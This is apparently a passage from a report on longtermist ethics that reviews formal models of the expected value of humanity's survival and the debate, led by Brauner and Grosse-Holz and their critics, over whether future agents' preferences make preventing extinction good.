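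Dividing our confidence among several moral theories requires more forecasting, because anyone who gives some weight to egalitarianism or perfectionism has to predict inequality or achievement as well as total welfare. We could decide without a forecast only if every theory that influenced the decision supported the same choice however the future turned out, and the theories compared so far do not.

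We may also be unsure how to treat risk. Someone who divides their confidence equally between expected value and squared probabilities could average the two results for the original gamble, giving (4 − 0.2) / 2 = +1.9 in favour of survival. Mogensen suggests that caution may deserve even less influence than this. Expected utility theory requires a neutral attitude to risk, and the view that rational people may adopt any attitude also allows it. Only the second view allows caution, so a person who wants to be sure of choosing rationally should be neutral. This argument does not refute Buchak's stronger claim that caution is compulsory when future people bear the risk, so anyone who gives that claim some credence still has a reason to give the worst futures more weight than their probability.

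## Formal models of the value of survival

So far this report has treated S, the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a single number. Several writers have built models that break it into parts, such as how long civilisation will last and how many beings will live in it. This makes it easier to see where S depends on assumptions about future goals, which it does in more than one place.

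### Survival, population and quality

Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, adds up the value of every future period t, which is usually a century:

V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t).

P(t) is the probability that civilisation lasts until t. If it does, N(t) is the expected number of morally relevant beings then, and Q(t) is the average value of their lives during that period. Suppose civilisation has an even chance of lasting until some century in which 10 billion people would have lives worth 2 units each. That century adds 0.5 × 10 billion × 2 = 10 billion units to V.

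Sittler contrasts this with what he and Ord call the trivial model, (1 − R) × A, where A is the value of humanity reaching its full potential and R is the total risk of extinction. He objects that it assigns no value to partial success and that people easily confuse R with the risk in this century alone. The model also has no term for a forecast of goals, because the definition of A already stipulates that humanity reaches its potential.

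In the longer model, such a forecast is most obviously relevant to Q. Sittler thinks the people who control the future will probably have good lives, since they could choose to have no descendants if life became unbearable. Most lives not worth living would then belong to beings without power. So he asks whether there will be such beings, and whether those in control will be altruistic or selfish. Selfish people would cause suffering on a vast scale only if they found it profitable, as they do with factory farming. War could also lower Q. Sittler mentions a standard model of a war of attrition in which, on average, fighting over the prize uses up its whole value. If Q is negative in the periods that matter most, raising P or N does harm.

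P also depends on goals. Ord suggests that if preventing extinction is clearly worthwhile, later generations may come to see this and reduce the risk themselves. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, is less hopeful, because each generation would bear the whole cost of its precautions but only a tiny part of the loss from extinction, and people tend to be impatient and only moderately altruistic. If one generation runs a 10% risk, 100,000 generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

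Sittler multiplies the expected population by the expected quality, which is correct only if the two are independent. But future beings' goals could affect both. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 10 billion people at quality +2 and one with a trillion beings at quality −1. The average population is 505 billion and the average quality is +0.5, so their product is about +250 billion. The true expected value is (20 billion − 1,000 billion) / 2 = −490 billion. Sittler expects population and quality to rise together if advanced technology makes life better for most beings. They could move in opposite directions if the civilisations most eager to grow care least about the beings they create.

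### Constant and growing value

The simplest models avoid the problem by giving every century the same value, v. In one that Ord devised, the risk of extinction is also constant, at r per century, and the expected number of further centuries is (1 − r)/r. That is 99 centuries if r is 1%, and one century if r is 50%. If we remove a fraction f of this century's risk, the expected number becomes

(1 − r(1 − f)) / r = (1 − r)/r + f.

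If extinction risk stays at r per century, removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds f expected centuries, whatever r is. Even removing all of it adds only one. A higher r means more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel out. The gain is larger if risk later falls. In Sittler's example, where risk drops from 10% to 0.1% per century after a thousand years, removing all of this century's risk adds about 39 expected centuries.

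We can use these models to estimate how many centuries are at stake, but we have to supply v ourselves. Keeping v constant means predicting that people's values and circumstances will never make life on the whole better or worse than it is now.

Muñoz Morán (2023) relaxed this assumption in *How bad would human extinction be?*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. His 20 scenarios combine four paths of risk with five paths of value. Risk can stay constant, decay towards a floor, or be high during one or two dangerous eras and low otherwise. Value can stay constant, grow in proportion to time or to its square or cube, or follow a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. He measures value in units of one year of the world in 2023, or about 8 billion people living at 85% of full health.

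The table converts figures from the technical version, Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, into lengths of time. Each entry shows how much time in the present world's life would be worth as much as lowering extinction risk by 0.01% of its level for five years.

| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 hours | 1 day | 9 days | 4 months | 180 years |
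| One dangerous era | 3 days | 11 months | 182 years | 54,600 years | 8,620 years |
| Two dangerous eras | 3 days | 9 months | 147 years | 44,100 years | 6,990 years |
| Decaying | 5 hours | 1 day | 12 days | 7 months | 203 years |

The largest entry is about a hundred million times the smallest. With one dangerous era, changing from constant to cubic growth multiplies the result by about six million, while adding a second dangerous era lowers the result by only about a fifth. So how value changes over time can matter far more than some details of how risk does.

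Each path of value partly depends on what later people will do. Cubic growth comes from models of space settlement, since a civilisation that spreads in all directions at a steady speed reaches a volume that grows with the cube of time. Its value would not grow this way if its people preferred to stay at home. If they took something like factory farming with them, negative value could grow just as fast. The entry of 54,600 years would then become −54,600 years, without any change in the risk. Muñoz Morán considers only positive values and leaves negative ones for later work, so we cannot use his 20 scenarios to judge whether survival is good.

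Future goals also affect how long a precaution lasts. Muñoz Morán imagines a law limiting the computing power available for AI, which a new government might repeal within five years, and an asteroid shield that might work for thousands of years. In the scenarios with one dangerous era, a precaution that lasts 50 years is worth about ten times as much as one that lasts five. He doubts that many precautions will last longer than 50 years.

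Readers of the version that Rethink Priorities published online objected to the minimum it sets on extinction risk. In the scenario with one dangerous era, the risk afterwards is 1 in 10,000 every year, which makes the chance of surviving another million years about 10⁻⁴³. One reader suggested treating the risk per century as constant but unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1). This gives an even chance of extinction in the first century, but the expected number of centuries survived is infinite because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. If every century has the same value, the expected value of the future is then infinitely positive or infinitely negative, depending only on whether the value of each century is positive or negative.

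In March 2025 Rethink Priorities proposed a broader model in which an action could change how value develops over time as well as how risk does. The model would also account for the action's cost and the chance that it backfires. Reducing the risk of extinction can conflict with making the future better. For example, a worldwide dictatorship might be good at preventing extinction but bad for the people who survived.

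### Three corrections and the wish for children

Thorstad argues that three mistakes in longtermists' calculations have led them to greatly overestimate the value of preventing extinction. He accepts total utilitarianism for the sake of argument and assumes that future lives will be good, so his corrections concern how large the future's value is, not whether it is positive.

The first mistake is to measure total risk over all of history instead of the risk in each period, which makes Bostrom's cut of one millionth of one percentage point look tiny. If risk is constant, even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving for a billion years requires a risk of less than two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, about 100,000 times higher.

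This correction is much weaker if risk will fall later. If humanity already has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, which is Beckstead's figure, then raising this century's chance of survival by one part in a million raises the long-run chance by 10⁻⁸, as Bostrom's calculation requires. Thorstad points out that longtermists who think we face great dangers now can claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value only if risk falls this far and stays low. He thinks there are good reasons to doubt that it will.

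The second mistake is to ignore other risks. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. Using the highest of their three estimates of that risk, they calculated that this would save a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. But humanity might survive a pandemic and still die out from another cause. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the spending reduces the biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100.

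The third mistake is to confuse how many people could live with how many will. Bostrom gets his figure of 10¹⁶ future lives by assuming a population of a billion for a billion years. But the world's fertility rate has fallen from over 5 children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and in 2022 it was 1.3 in Italy and 1.1 in South Korea. Women's opportunities, religion and ideas about family life now affect the number of births more than the food supply does. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the rate settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 25 billion future people, Bostrom's cut in risk would save an expected 250 lives instead of 100 million.

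This enormous change comes almost entirely from an assumption about how many children people will want. Geruso and Spears assume that fertility will stay below replacement for many centuries, even as culture and technology change in ways nobody can foresee. Some critics expect groups that favour large families to make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad replies that fertility is also falling in those groups and that children don't reliably adopt their parents' attitudes to family size. He may be right about the next century or two, but the argument has to hold for much longer.

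Space settlement also depends on people's motives. Thorstad adapts a model by Christian Tarsney in which humanity spreads from star to star at a tenth of the speed of light. In Tarsney's version, spending on extinction risk does more good than spending on global health if the risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad supposes instead that settlers don't want to leave a planet until it becomes crowded, which takes a thousand years. This lowers the threshold to about 0.15% per century.

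He adds that digital minds "programmed to value expansion" would be much more likely than humans to fill the space available. Their designers would have decided what they want, at least in this respect. But a wish to expand implies only that N would be large. We would still need to know whether the minds could suffer and how they would treat one another.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, uses a model with only two factors. "Surviving" is the probability that nothing happens this century to lock humanity into a future of almost no value. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if we avoid that, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is roughly their product:

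Surviving × Flourishing.

Flourishing corresponds to S in the basic formula and is measured on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1.

MacAskill's illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are 0.8 for Surviving and 0.1 for Flourishing, so the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing all risk to survival would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Achieving the best feasible future whenever we survive would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 0.1 to 0.125 would be as good as removing all risk to survival, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10.

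The result is very sensitive to the two figures. With Surviving at 0.99 and Flourishing at 0.01, closing the Flourishing gap is worth 9,801 times as much as closing the Surviving gap. With Surviving at 0.65 and Flourishing at 0.5, the ratio is only 1.9. If the two figures are equal, the gaps are equally important. MacAskill's case therefore depends on a low value for Flourishing, which he and Fin Moorhouse defend by arguing that the best futures are a narrow target that future people probably won't aim at.

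Flourishing is measured against the best feasible future, which MacAskill defines as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well we think things could go, so a future at 10% could still be wonderful by present standards. The ratio therefore measures how much room there is for improvement, which doesn't tell us how much improvement anyone can achieve. Suppose we learned that the best feasible future would be ten times better than we had thought, but our expectations about more ordinary futures stayed the same. Flourishing would fall from 10% to about 1%, and the ratio would rise from 36 to about 396, but a project that made an ordinary future slightly better would do no more good than before.

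MacAskill considers this the strongest objection. He is less sure that people can find effective ways to improve Flourishing, so he claims only that such work has roughly the same priority as work on survival. On his figures, a gain of one percentage point in Flourishing is worth eight times as much as the same gain in Surviving. A given budget would therefore be better spent on preventing extinction if it could raise Surviving by more than eight times as many points as it could raise Flourishing. He suggests trying to prevent a concentration of power and to give advanced AI systems good values, but nobody has measured how much these efforts would raise Flourishing.

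The model also assumes that Flourishing is positive, as MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell state in a supplement to the essays. They count risks of astronomical suffering as risks to Flourishing, so it could in principle be negative. If it were −0.1, removing all the risk to survival would lower the value of the future from −0.08 to −0.10.

The value of our survival also depends on whether another civilisation would replace ours. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that other animals on Earth would eventually develop a civilisation if humans alone died out. They think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. Suppose our future would be worth 10 on average and 100 at best, and that without us, aliens would use half the resources we would have used, about as well as we would. If we met them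 and shared those resources equally, we would displace alien value worth 2.5. Flourishing would then be (10 − 2.5) / (100 − 2.5), or about 8%, instead of 10%. This calculation requires forecasting aliens' goals as well as our own.

If humanity will probably die out in some later century anyway, the value of surviving this century and the value of improving the future both fall by the same proportion. Later extinction risks therefore don't affect the comparison between the two, as long as neither kind of work changes those risks. MacAskill and Trammell think that efforts to reduce later risks would look more like work on Flourishing, because they would probably involve making future people wiser or better at working together.

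### Which worlds would be saved

Even a correct estimate of the value of survival could be misleading if the worlds that need saving are worse than average. In *Which World Gets Saved*, Trammell (2018) supposes that we don't know how violent human nature is. Violence may decline until people live in lasting peace, or anger and cruelty may always return, bringing wars and mass torture. An asteroid strike is equally likely in either case, but a war that kills everyone is more likely if human nature is violent, so efforts to prevent such a war disproportionately save violent worlds. If those worlds would have a terrible future, the risk of war acts as what Trammell calls a "fuse", because a war could end humanity before that future arrives.

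A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a careful world, with a 1% risk of extinction and a future worth 10, or a reckless one, with a 50% risk and a future worth 1. The chance that removing the risk saves us is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.255,

and the expected gain is

0.5 × 0.01 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.30.

The worlds we save are therefore worth about 1.18 on average (0.30 / 0.255), while the worlds that would survive anyway average about 6.98. Using the second figure to value the worlds we save would overestimate the benefit by a factor of about six. If the reckless world's future were worth −1, removing the risk would have an expected value of −0.20, even though the worlds that survive without our help would still average about 6.3.

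MacAskill takes this as another reason to work on Flourishing, since a world that only just avoids catastrophe is more likely to be badly coordinated or badly run. But the size of the effect depends on how closely the cause of a catastrophe is tied to people's lasting goals. One of Trammell's readers pointed out that much of the risk comes from accidents, and that if people stop someone from destroying the world, this is evidence that they can restrain such people in future. Another thought that one person's decision to start a nuclear war might be weak evidence of how people in general will behave in the long run.

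Some ways of preventing war could have the opposite effect. A project that reduces the risk by making people kinder succeeds mainly in worlds where people have become kinder, and these are probably better worlds to save. Applying Trammell's argument therefore requires a separate forecast for each danger and each way of preventing it. One reader who had often used this kind of reasoning to set priorities was unsure it had ever led to a useful conclusion.

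The cause of extinction can also determine whether other animals would survive us. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, argues that the value of preventing extinction depends on how extinction would happen, and that this value could be negative in expectation.

### Very bad futures

An estimate of the future's value may depend mostly on outcomes that are unlikely. Suppose that survival leads to a future worth +1 with a probability of 60%, to one worth nothing with a probability of 30%, and to one worth −x with a probability of 10%. Then

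S = 0.6 − 0.1x,

which is negative if x is more than 6.

The value of x could be that large if the bad future contained seven times as many beings, each as badly off as those in the good future are well off, or the same number with much more intense suffering. MacAskill also tentatively estimates, allowing for uncertainty between moral theories, that suffering should count for about four to ten times as much as happiness. If x measures the bad future before we apply this weight, S becomes negative when x exceeds 1.5 with a weight of four, or 0.6 with a weight of ten. MacAskill still suspects that making good futures better deserves priority over preventing astronomical suffering, partly because he expects people to create terrible things less often than they miss chances to create good ones.

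The probability of the bad future matters as much as its size, and small probabilities are hard to estimate. Suppose x is 6 and the probability of the good future stays at 60%, so that any change in the probability of the bad future means an equal and opposite change for the neutral one. S is +0.48 if the probability of the bad future is 2%, but −0.30 if it is 15%. A forecaster would need good evidence to tell these probabilities apart, and there is very little evidence about events that have never happened.

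Because the bad future affects S so much, reducing its probability may be better than reducing extinction risk even when S is positive. If x is 3, S is 0.3. With a 10% risk of extinction, cutting that risk to 9% is worth 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. Cutting the probability of the bad future from 10% to 9%, and making the neutral one more likely instead, is worth 0.9 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.027, which is nine times as much. People could try to prevent the bad future without knowing whether S is positive, if they knew that it would come from indifference to the suffering of powerless beings.

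## Will future agents want what we would want?

In 2018 Brauner and Grosse-Holz defended preventing human extinction by arguing that future agents are far more likely to do harm through indifference than through malice. Future agents may want what we would want, or they may want things that mean nothing to us, but they probably won't want exactly what we would abhor. If that is right, we can expect the future to be good on balance without knowing much about what future agents will value.

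### The argument from preferences

The argument has roughly this form:

1. Future agents will have powerful tools for shaping the world as they prefer.
2. Many of their preferences will be about the world beyond themselves.
3. These preferences may be parallel to our reflected preferences, unrelated to them or opposed to them, and opposition is much the least likely.
4. So the effects that future agents intend will be good on balance, judged by our reflected preferences.
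5. Harmful side effects probably won't outweigh the intended effects.
6. So the future is good in expectation.

The first premise extrapolates from the past, when technology made it easier to help others. Someone who finds an injured stranger can now call an ambulance instead of carrying them home and nursing them. But technology also makes harm easier, as weapons of mass destruction do, so powerful tools increase the possible good and harm without determining which will be greater.

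The second premise concerns people's preferences about things that will never affect them. Parents want their children to be happy even if the parents would never find out. Such preferences can also be cruel. A soldier who wants his enemies dead so that his side can take their land is thinking of his own advantage, but he may also hate them enough to want them to suffer even when he gains nothing. Competition could remove altruistic preferences over time, though Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect a considerable share to remain.

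The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Parallel preferences match our reflected ones exactly. Agents with opposed preferences value exactly what we would disvalue, and agents with unrelated preferences value what we regard as neutral. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give two reasons for thinking opposition is unlikely. If future agents care about moral reflection, they will have more time, knowledge and intelligence for it than we have, which should bring them closer to our reflected preferences. If they don't reflect, or if their values drift, they could come to want so many different things that their goals will almost certainly be unrelated to ours. A standard example is an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no particular aversion to flourishing life, and we have none to paperclips.

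Human goals aren't scattered at random, so the second reason works less well for them. People who hate someone know what that person cares about and target it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore need evidence about human beings, and they offer some. Societies pass laws against hurting people but not against helping them. If 5% of a society wanted some powerless group to suffer and 95% did not, fewer than 5% would probably act on it, because the majority would penalize them. People today cause a great deal of suffering, but mostly because they are indifferent or lazy. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that all this is hard to quantify.

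Preferences can also conflict when nobody is cruel. One reader of the article imagined that a third of humanity thinks pleasure without liberty is worse than meaningless, another third cares most about earning rewards, and the rest want pure bliss. If any of these groups filled the universe with its own ideal, the other two might consider the result worse than extinction. Brauner replied that such groups would have a lot to gain from compromise. This is plausible, but it adds a prediction about whether they would be willing to bargain.

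### Why it might hold across moral views

Beckstead's argument assumes that future centuries will go about as well as ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz start from a weaker forecast, that future agents are more likely to share the preferences we would have after reflection than to oppose them. Their forecast leaves open what future agents will want, how closely they will agree with us, and whether most of their resources will go to things we would consider worthless.

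The argument also doesn't specify what our reflected preferences are. A hedonist and someone who values knowledge for its own sake can both use it, because each compares future agents' preferences with their own reflected ones. Someone later asked Brauner whether the conclusion would still hold if future people were mostly deontologists, who put duties and rights before good consequences, or saw no point in creating happy lives. He answered from memory that most of the arguments don't require future agents to be total utilitarians.

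People with very unusual values can't rely on future agents wanting what they would want. Suppose that after reflection you would still think it wrong to spread life to other planets, while most people would think it noble. The more altruistic future agents were, the harder they would work against you. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this limit. They also concede that people's moral intuitions may depend on where their reflection starts. If so, there may be no single set of preferences that reflection would lead future agents towards.

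### Side effects and powerless beings

Good intentions on balance do not guarantee a good future, because agents can do enormous harm as a side effect of pursuing unrelated goals. Conservationists do not want wild animals to suffer, and people who worry about that suffering have nothing against ecosystems as such, but one group may want to protect a habitat that the other would rather see disappear. Slave owners wanted wealth, and conquerors have often wanted only their neighbours' resources, but their victims probably lost more than the winners gained.

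Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect powerful future agents to fare well, because they will use their tools to improve their own lives and because a civilisation that has avoided extinction for long enough to settle space must be fairly good at cooperation. Anthony DiGiovanni is less confident in his long 2021 reply to their article, since game theory offers several explanations of how rational agents can miss huge gains from trade.

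The value of the future may depend mostly on how life goes for powerless beings, because there could be so many of them. Future agents might raise animals for meat, release insects to make other planets habitable, or run digital minds as workers, experimental subjects and entertainment. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that such "tools" could outnumber powerful agents many times over if digital minds can feel.

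Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that if powerful beings are indifferent to powerless ones, the effects on the powerless are random, with an average of zero. A reader objected that our indifference to chickens has led to cramped cages, disease and breeding that causes chronic pain, and that their wild relatives, red junglefowl, plausibly have better lives. Digital workers might suffer similarly if their owners kept demanding more of them and had no reason to make the work pleasant. Brauner replied that using such a being should be compared with never creating it, so its life could still be good even in worse conditions than it was designed for. He added that we know very little about how people will make and use tools in the far future, which was one reason for assuming an average of zero.

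The reader's argument seems stronger. Ignorance is a reason to consider a wide range of outcomes, but not to assume that the range is centered on zero. Farmed animals are the main example we have of sentient tools, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves think that an average life on a factory farm is probably not worth living. DiGiovanni similarly points out that someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent a large increase in the suffering people cause would have been badly wrong.

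Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that even a little concern would help a lot, because future agents could probably avoid most of their tools' suffering and keep most of the productivity. Farming is again a discouraging precedent. They note that most people say they care about the welfare of farm animals, yet 93% of those animals live on factory farms. Concern might achieve more if humane treatment became cheaper. Until then, it matters a lot whether the beings who can be harmed also have the power to refuse. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, leaves this question open. If most sentient beings could leave bad conditions, they could protect themselves, but he thinks that small, strange minds without political power may be very numerous.

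### Minds made to be happy or to suffer

The argument might hold even if most side effects were bad, because future agents could create minds solely to make them happy. EA Forum's *Hedonium* defines hedonium as matter and energy arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. It credits the researcher Carl Shulman with that term and with its opposite, "dolorium", for matter and energy arranged to produce pain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that minds designed in this way could have far more intense or extensive experiences than minds designed for work. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, only part of that goes into conscious experience, and only a small part of conscious experience is the best or worst we can feel.

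A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose future agents spend 20% of their resources on creating happiness, 0.5% on creating suffering and the remaining 79.5% on goals unrelated to ours. Let each percent spent on happiness be worth +1 and each percent spent on suffering be worth −1. The intended effects are then worth

20 − 0.5 = 19.5.

If the other 79.5% does a thousandth as much harm per unit of resources as deliberately created suffering, it subtracts only about 0.08. It would have to do nearly a quarter as much harm per unit to cancel the intended effects. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a similar point when they say that good futures will contain more net value than bad futures contain net disvalue, because agents in good futures aim at what we value, while hardly any agents in bad futures aim at what we would hate.

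The numbers are invented, except for the 40 to 1 ratio between happiness and suffering, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz use elsewhere and call a wild guess. The model also depends on the assumption that someone will want to create happy minds on a large scale. If nobody does, the 20% disappears and the result depends on side effects. This makes Brauner's answer about deontologists seem too quick. The deontologists' future might contain kind and contented people, but a total utilitarian could no longer count on vast amounts of deliberately created happiness to outweigh the harm done as a side effect.

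Agents could also create suffering deliberately without valuing it. Anthis imagines someone threatening to torture many simulated copies of a rival unless the rival hands over its resources. He thinks agents might prevent such threats by committing in advance to ignore them, and that successful threats may rarely need to be carried out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect agents to devote few resources to threats, since a world full of them is bad for everybody. Besides threats and sadism, Anthis lists revenge, justice, religion, war games and scientific experiments as motives, and people who acted on most of these would think they had good reasons.

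### Do pleasure and pain cost the same?

The model assumes that a unit of resources can produce as much happiness as suffering. Shulman considered whether this is true in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). He pointed out that life on Earth uses a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy, and animal nervous systems use less still, so a technologically advanced civilisation could produce far more pleasure or pain than exists now. According to Knutsson's reply (2017), Shulman's answer is that a joule of energy could produce as many units of pleasure as of pain. Knutsson responds to what Shulman says about energy and intensity, and about symmetry, but doesn't dispute that people could create beings with greater pleasures and pains than ours.

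Our own experience seems to count against Shulman, because the worst pains feel more intense than the best pleasures. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who take the ideas from Shulman, suggest that evolution could explain this:

- Animals try to end pain quickly and to prolong pleasure. A painful event therefore tends to be shorter, and has to be more intense to teach the same lesson.
- A single injury can destroy an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating can do as much good.
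- An animal that never tired of eating would neglect everything else, so boredom and satiety limit pleasure. Pain needs less protection of this kind, since an animal has to find a remedy before it can switch pain off.

If this is right, intense pain is a feature of animals that evolved, and engineers could design minds without it. The same explanation then supports pessimism about wild animals and a more hopeful view of digital minds. There is less reason for hope if engineers breed digital minds by trial and error and keep the best performers, because this could reproduce some of the same pressures. An article on Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering discusses whether artificial minds could run on "gradients of bliss", where a drop in pleasure would do the job that pain does in animals. It leaves the possibility open but expresses doubt that our robot descendants would be altruistic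 enough to build minds this way.

Others deny that pleasure and pain are symmetrical. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a view, with roots in Epicurus, on which we are mainly motivated to satisfy needs and desires. Perfect contentment is then as good as experience can get, so agony has no positive counterpart. On that view, better technology would let agents make suffering much worse but could never raise happiness above contentment.

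Part of the disagreement is about units. We could call a pleasure and a pain equal if we would be morally indifferent between having both and having neither. Someone who gives suffering extra weight would then count a smaller pain as equal to a given pleasure, so a joule would produce more units of pain. If we instead call them equal when they take the same energy to produce, Shulman's claim becomes true by definition, but we still have to ask which matters more. Anthis thinks there is no natural unit, and points out that an empirical difference in the energy they require can be redescribed as a difference in their moral weight.

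Whichever description we choose, the size of the difference is crucial. If suffering counts for k times as much as happiness per unit of resources, the intended effects in the model are worth

20 − 0.5k,

which is zero when k is 40. With a k of 100, a figure Anthis uses to illustrate how far people's evaluations could diverge, the result is −30, even though future agents still spend forty times as much on happiness.

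### The critics' premises

DiGiovanni aims much of his reply at the moral assumption that enough happiness can make up for any suffering. He argues that total utilitarians who accept it face the very repugnant conclusion, which says that a world of people with wonderful lives and no suffering is worse than some world where a far larger number of people do nothing but suffer, as long as that world also contains an enormous number of lives barely worth living. He finds this unacceptable and fears that the future may resemble a milder version of it, with astronomically many miserable lives among many more that are neutral or good.

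In 2022, five people raised a similar objection when they criticised the article as an exercise, a practice known as red teaming. One of them argued that a perfectly rational hedonist might refuse a week of the worst possible torture, however much happiness came in return. He imagined a graph of the happiness needed to compensate for each amount of suffering. He thinks the curve may shoot up towards infinity at some level of suffering, beyond which no compensation is enough, whereas on the usual view it keeps rising but always stays finite.

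If either critic is right, it is not enough for future agents to spend more on happiness than on suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz largely concede this, since they say settling space looks bad on strongly suffering-focused views. They claim only that it looks good on most views that measure value by welfare, not on an overwhelming majority of them.

DiGiovanni also argues that even if future agents had idealised versions of most people's present preferences, those preferences could lead to a bad future. Evolution favours creatures that think life is worth living, and cultures that discourage having children tend to die out, so any civilisation that lasts will probably approve of spreading life, whether or not the lives are good. If future people know more about ethics than we do, they may use their technology better than we would, but that doesn't mean the result will be better than nothing.

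The strength of this objection depends on whose preferences we use to judge the future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use the preferences we would have after reflection. If reflection would remove our bias towards existence, future agents who reflect may lose it too. Otherwise, we would share their bias and approve of the result. The objection is strongest for someone who expects to end up with a suffering-focused view while most future agents do not, and the article already makes an exception for people with unusual values.

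Another of his objections doesn't depend on giving suffering extra weight. Many longtermists think that value is complex, so a future of simple pleasure without knowledge, freedom or real relationships would be worth little. Intense pain, however, seems very bad on its own. A good future would then need many things at once, and each unit of value might take far more resources to produce. In the model, if happiness alone is worth a hundredth as much per unit of resources, the intended effects come to 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. But future agents who share our reflected preferences would know what else was missing and could try to supply it, though it is hard to guess whether they could do so without using far more resources.

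Anthis objects to relying on a few arguments. The main one, which he calls "value through intent", is that people increasingly shape the world to their wishes and tend to want good more than bad. He replies that corporations and governments develop aims of their own, and that people have committed many atrocities with supposedly good intentions. He adds that factory farming is hard to dismiss as an unintended harm, because people can now stop it and choose not to.

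He scores this argument and 22 others on how strongly each supports expecting a good or bad future, then combines the scores in several ways. The total is highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how the total varies when he changes the method of adding up or uses other people's scores, not how likely good and bad futures are. The scores are subjective, and many of the arguments overlap. A long list can also hide differences in scale. If future agents fill galaxies with minds designed for bliss, that could matter more than everything else on the list.

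Brauner answered some of Anthis's earlier objections in 2018. He did not consider the argument from preferences very strong on its own. He put more weight on the chance that other civilisations would replace ours, on suffering elsewhere that our descendants might relieve, and on the smaller catastrophes that work against extinction also prevents. He was also more confident that preventing extinction is good than that it is the best thing to work on. Anthis and DiGiovanni mainly oppose the second claim.

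The red team agreed to argue against the article before doing much of the research, so its members' final opinions could differ from the case they made. Two of them put the chance that preventing extinction is good at 50% and 55%, and a third put it at 85%. A fourth put it at 95% for extinction caused by AI and 75% for extinction from other causes, because he thought powerful agents were much more likely to optimise for value than for disvalue, which is close to the argument he had set out to criticise. The member who wrote about torture gave only a 30% chance that lowering the risk of extinction while changing nothing else would be good, but a 75% chance that real efforts to prevent extinction, taken together, are good.

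### If another civilisation would replace us

All of this concerns S, but preventing extinction is worth S − E, and E may not be zero if another civilisation would take our place. We would then need to compare its values with those of our descendants. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that our reflected preferences probably depend in part on human culture and the structure of human brains, so our descendants should come closer to sharing them than aliens or another species would. Several readers of a draft of their paper disagreed, expecting their own reflected preferences not to depend on anything peculiarly human.

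Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider two people. Ana expects our descendants to do more harm than good if they settle space, and Chris expects the reverse. Suppose Ana thinks our descendants would create 40 units of value and 60 of disvalue, while Chris thinks they would create 80 and 20. Both believe that if we go extinct, there is an even chance that another civilisation will settle space. They expect it to produce 100 units in total, as ours would, but with half the ratio of value to disvalue.

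| | Our descendants (S) | The other civilisation | Extinction (E) | S − E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 − 60 = −20 | 25 − 75 = −50 | −25 | +5 |
| Chris | 80 − 20 = +60 | 67 − 33 = about +33 | About +17 | About +43 |

Ana should now support survival, even though she still expects it to turn out badly. Chris has less reason to support it than before, because the other civilisation would also do some good. If that civilisation's ratio were only an eighth as favourable as ours, he would expect it to do net harm, and S − E would rise to about 77. So the possibility of replacement always moves a pessimist towards survival, but it can move an optimist either way. Someone who gives Ana's and Chris's forecasts equal weight would raise their estimate of S − E from 20 to about 24.

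The result depends on the replacement doing a lot of harm. If the other civilisation cared about entirely different things and produced only a tenth as much value and disvalue, E would be −2.5 for Ana, and she would still oppose survival. More generally, DiGiovanni states that if other agents would settle space with probability p, a pessimist should favour survival only if those agents' future would be more than 1/p times as bad as ours. With an even chance, that means more than twice as bad. A new species on Earth might need millions of years to reach our level of technology, and aliens might arrive much later still. By then less of the universe would be within reach, so they could do less harm.

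Nobody knows whether other civilisations would be worse than ours. DiGiovanni notes that we have only one example, and the evidence from it is mixed. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to strangers and, to some degree, to animals, but they have also built factory farms and committed genocide. The red team added that descendants who settled space might meet aliens doing the same, and that a war between them could be worse than either civilisation settling space alone.

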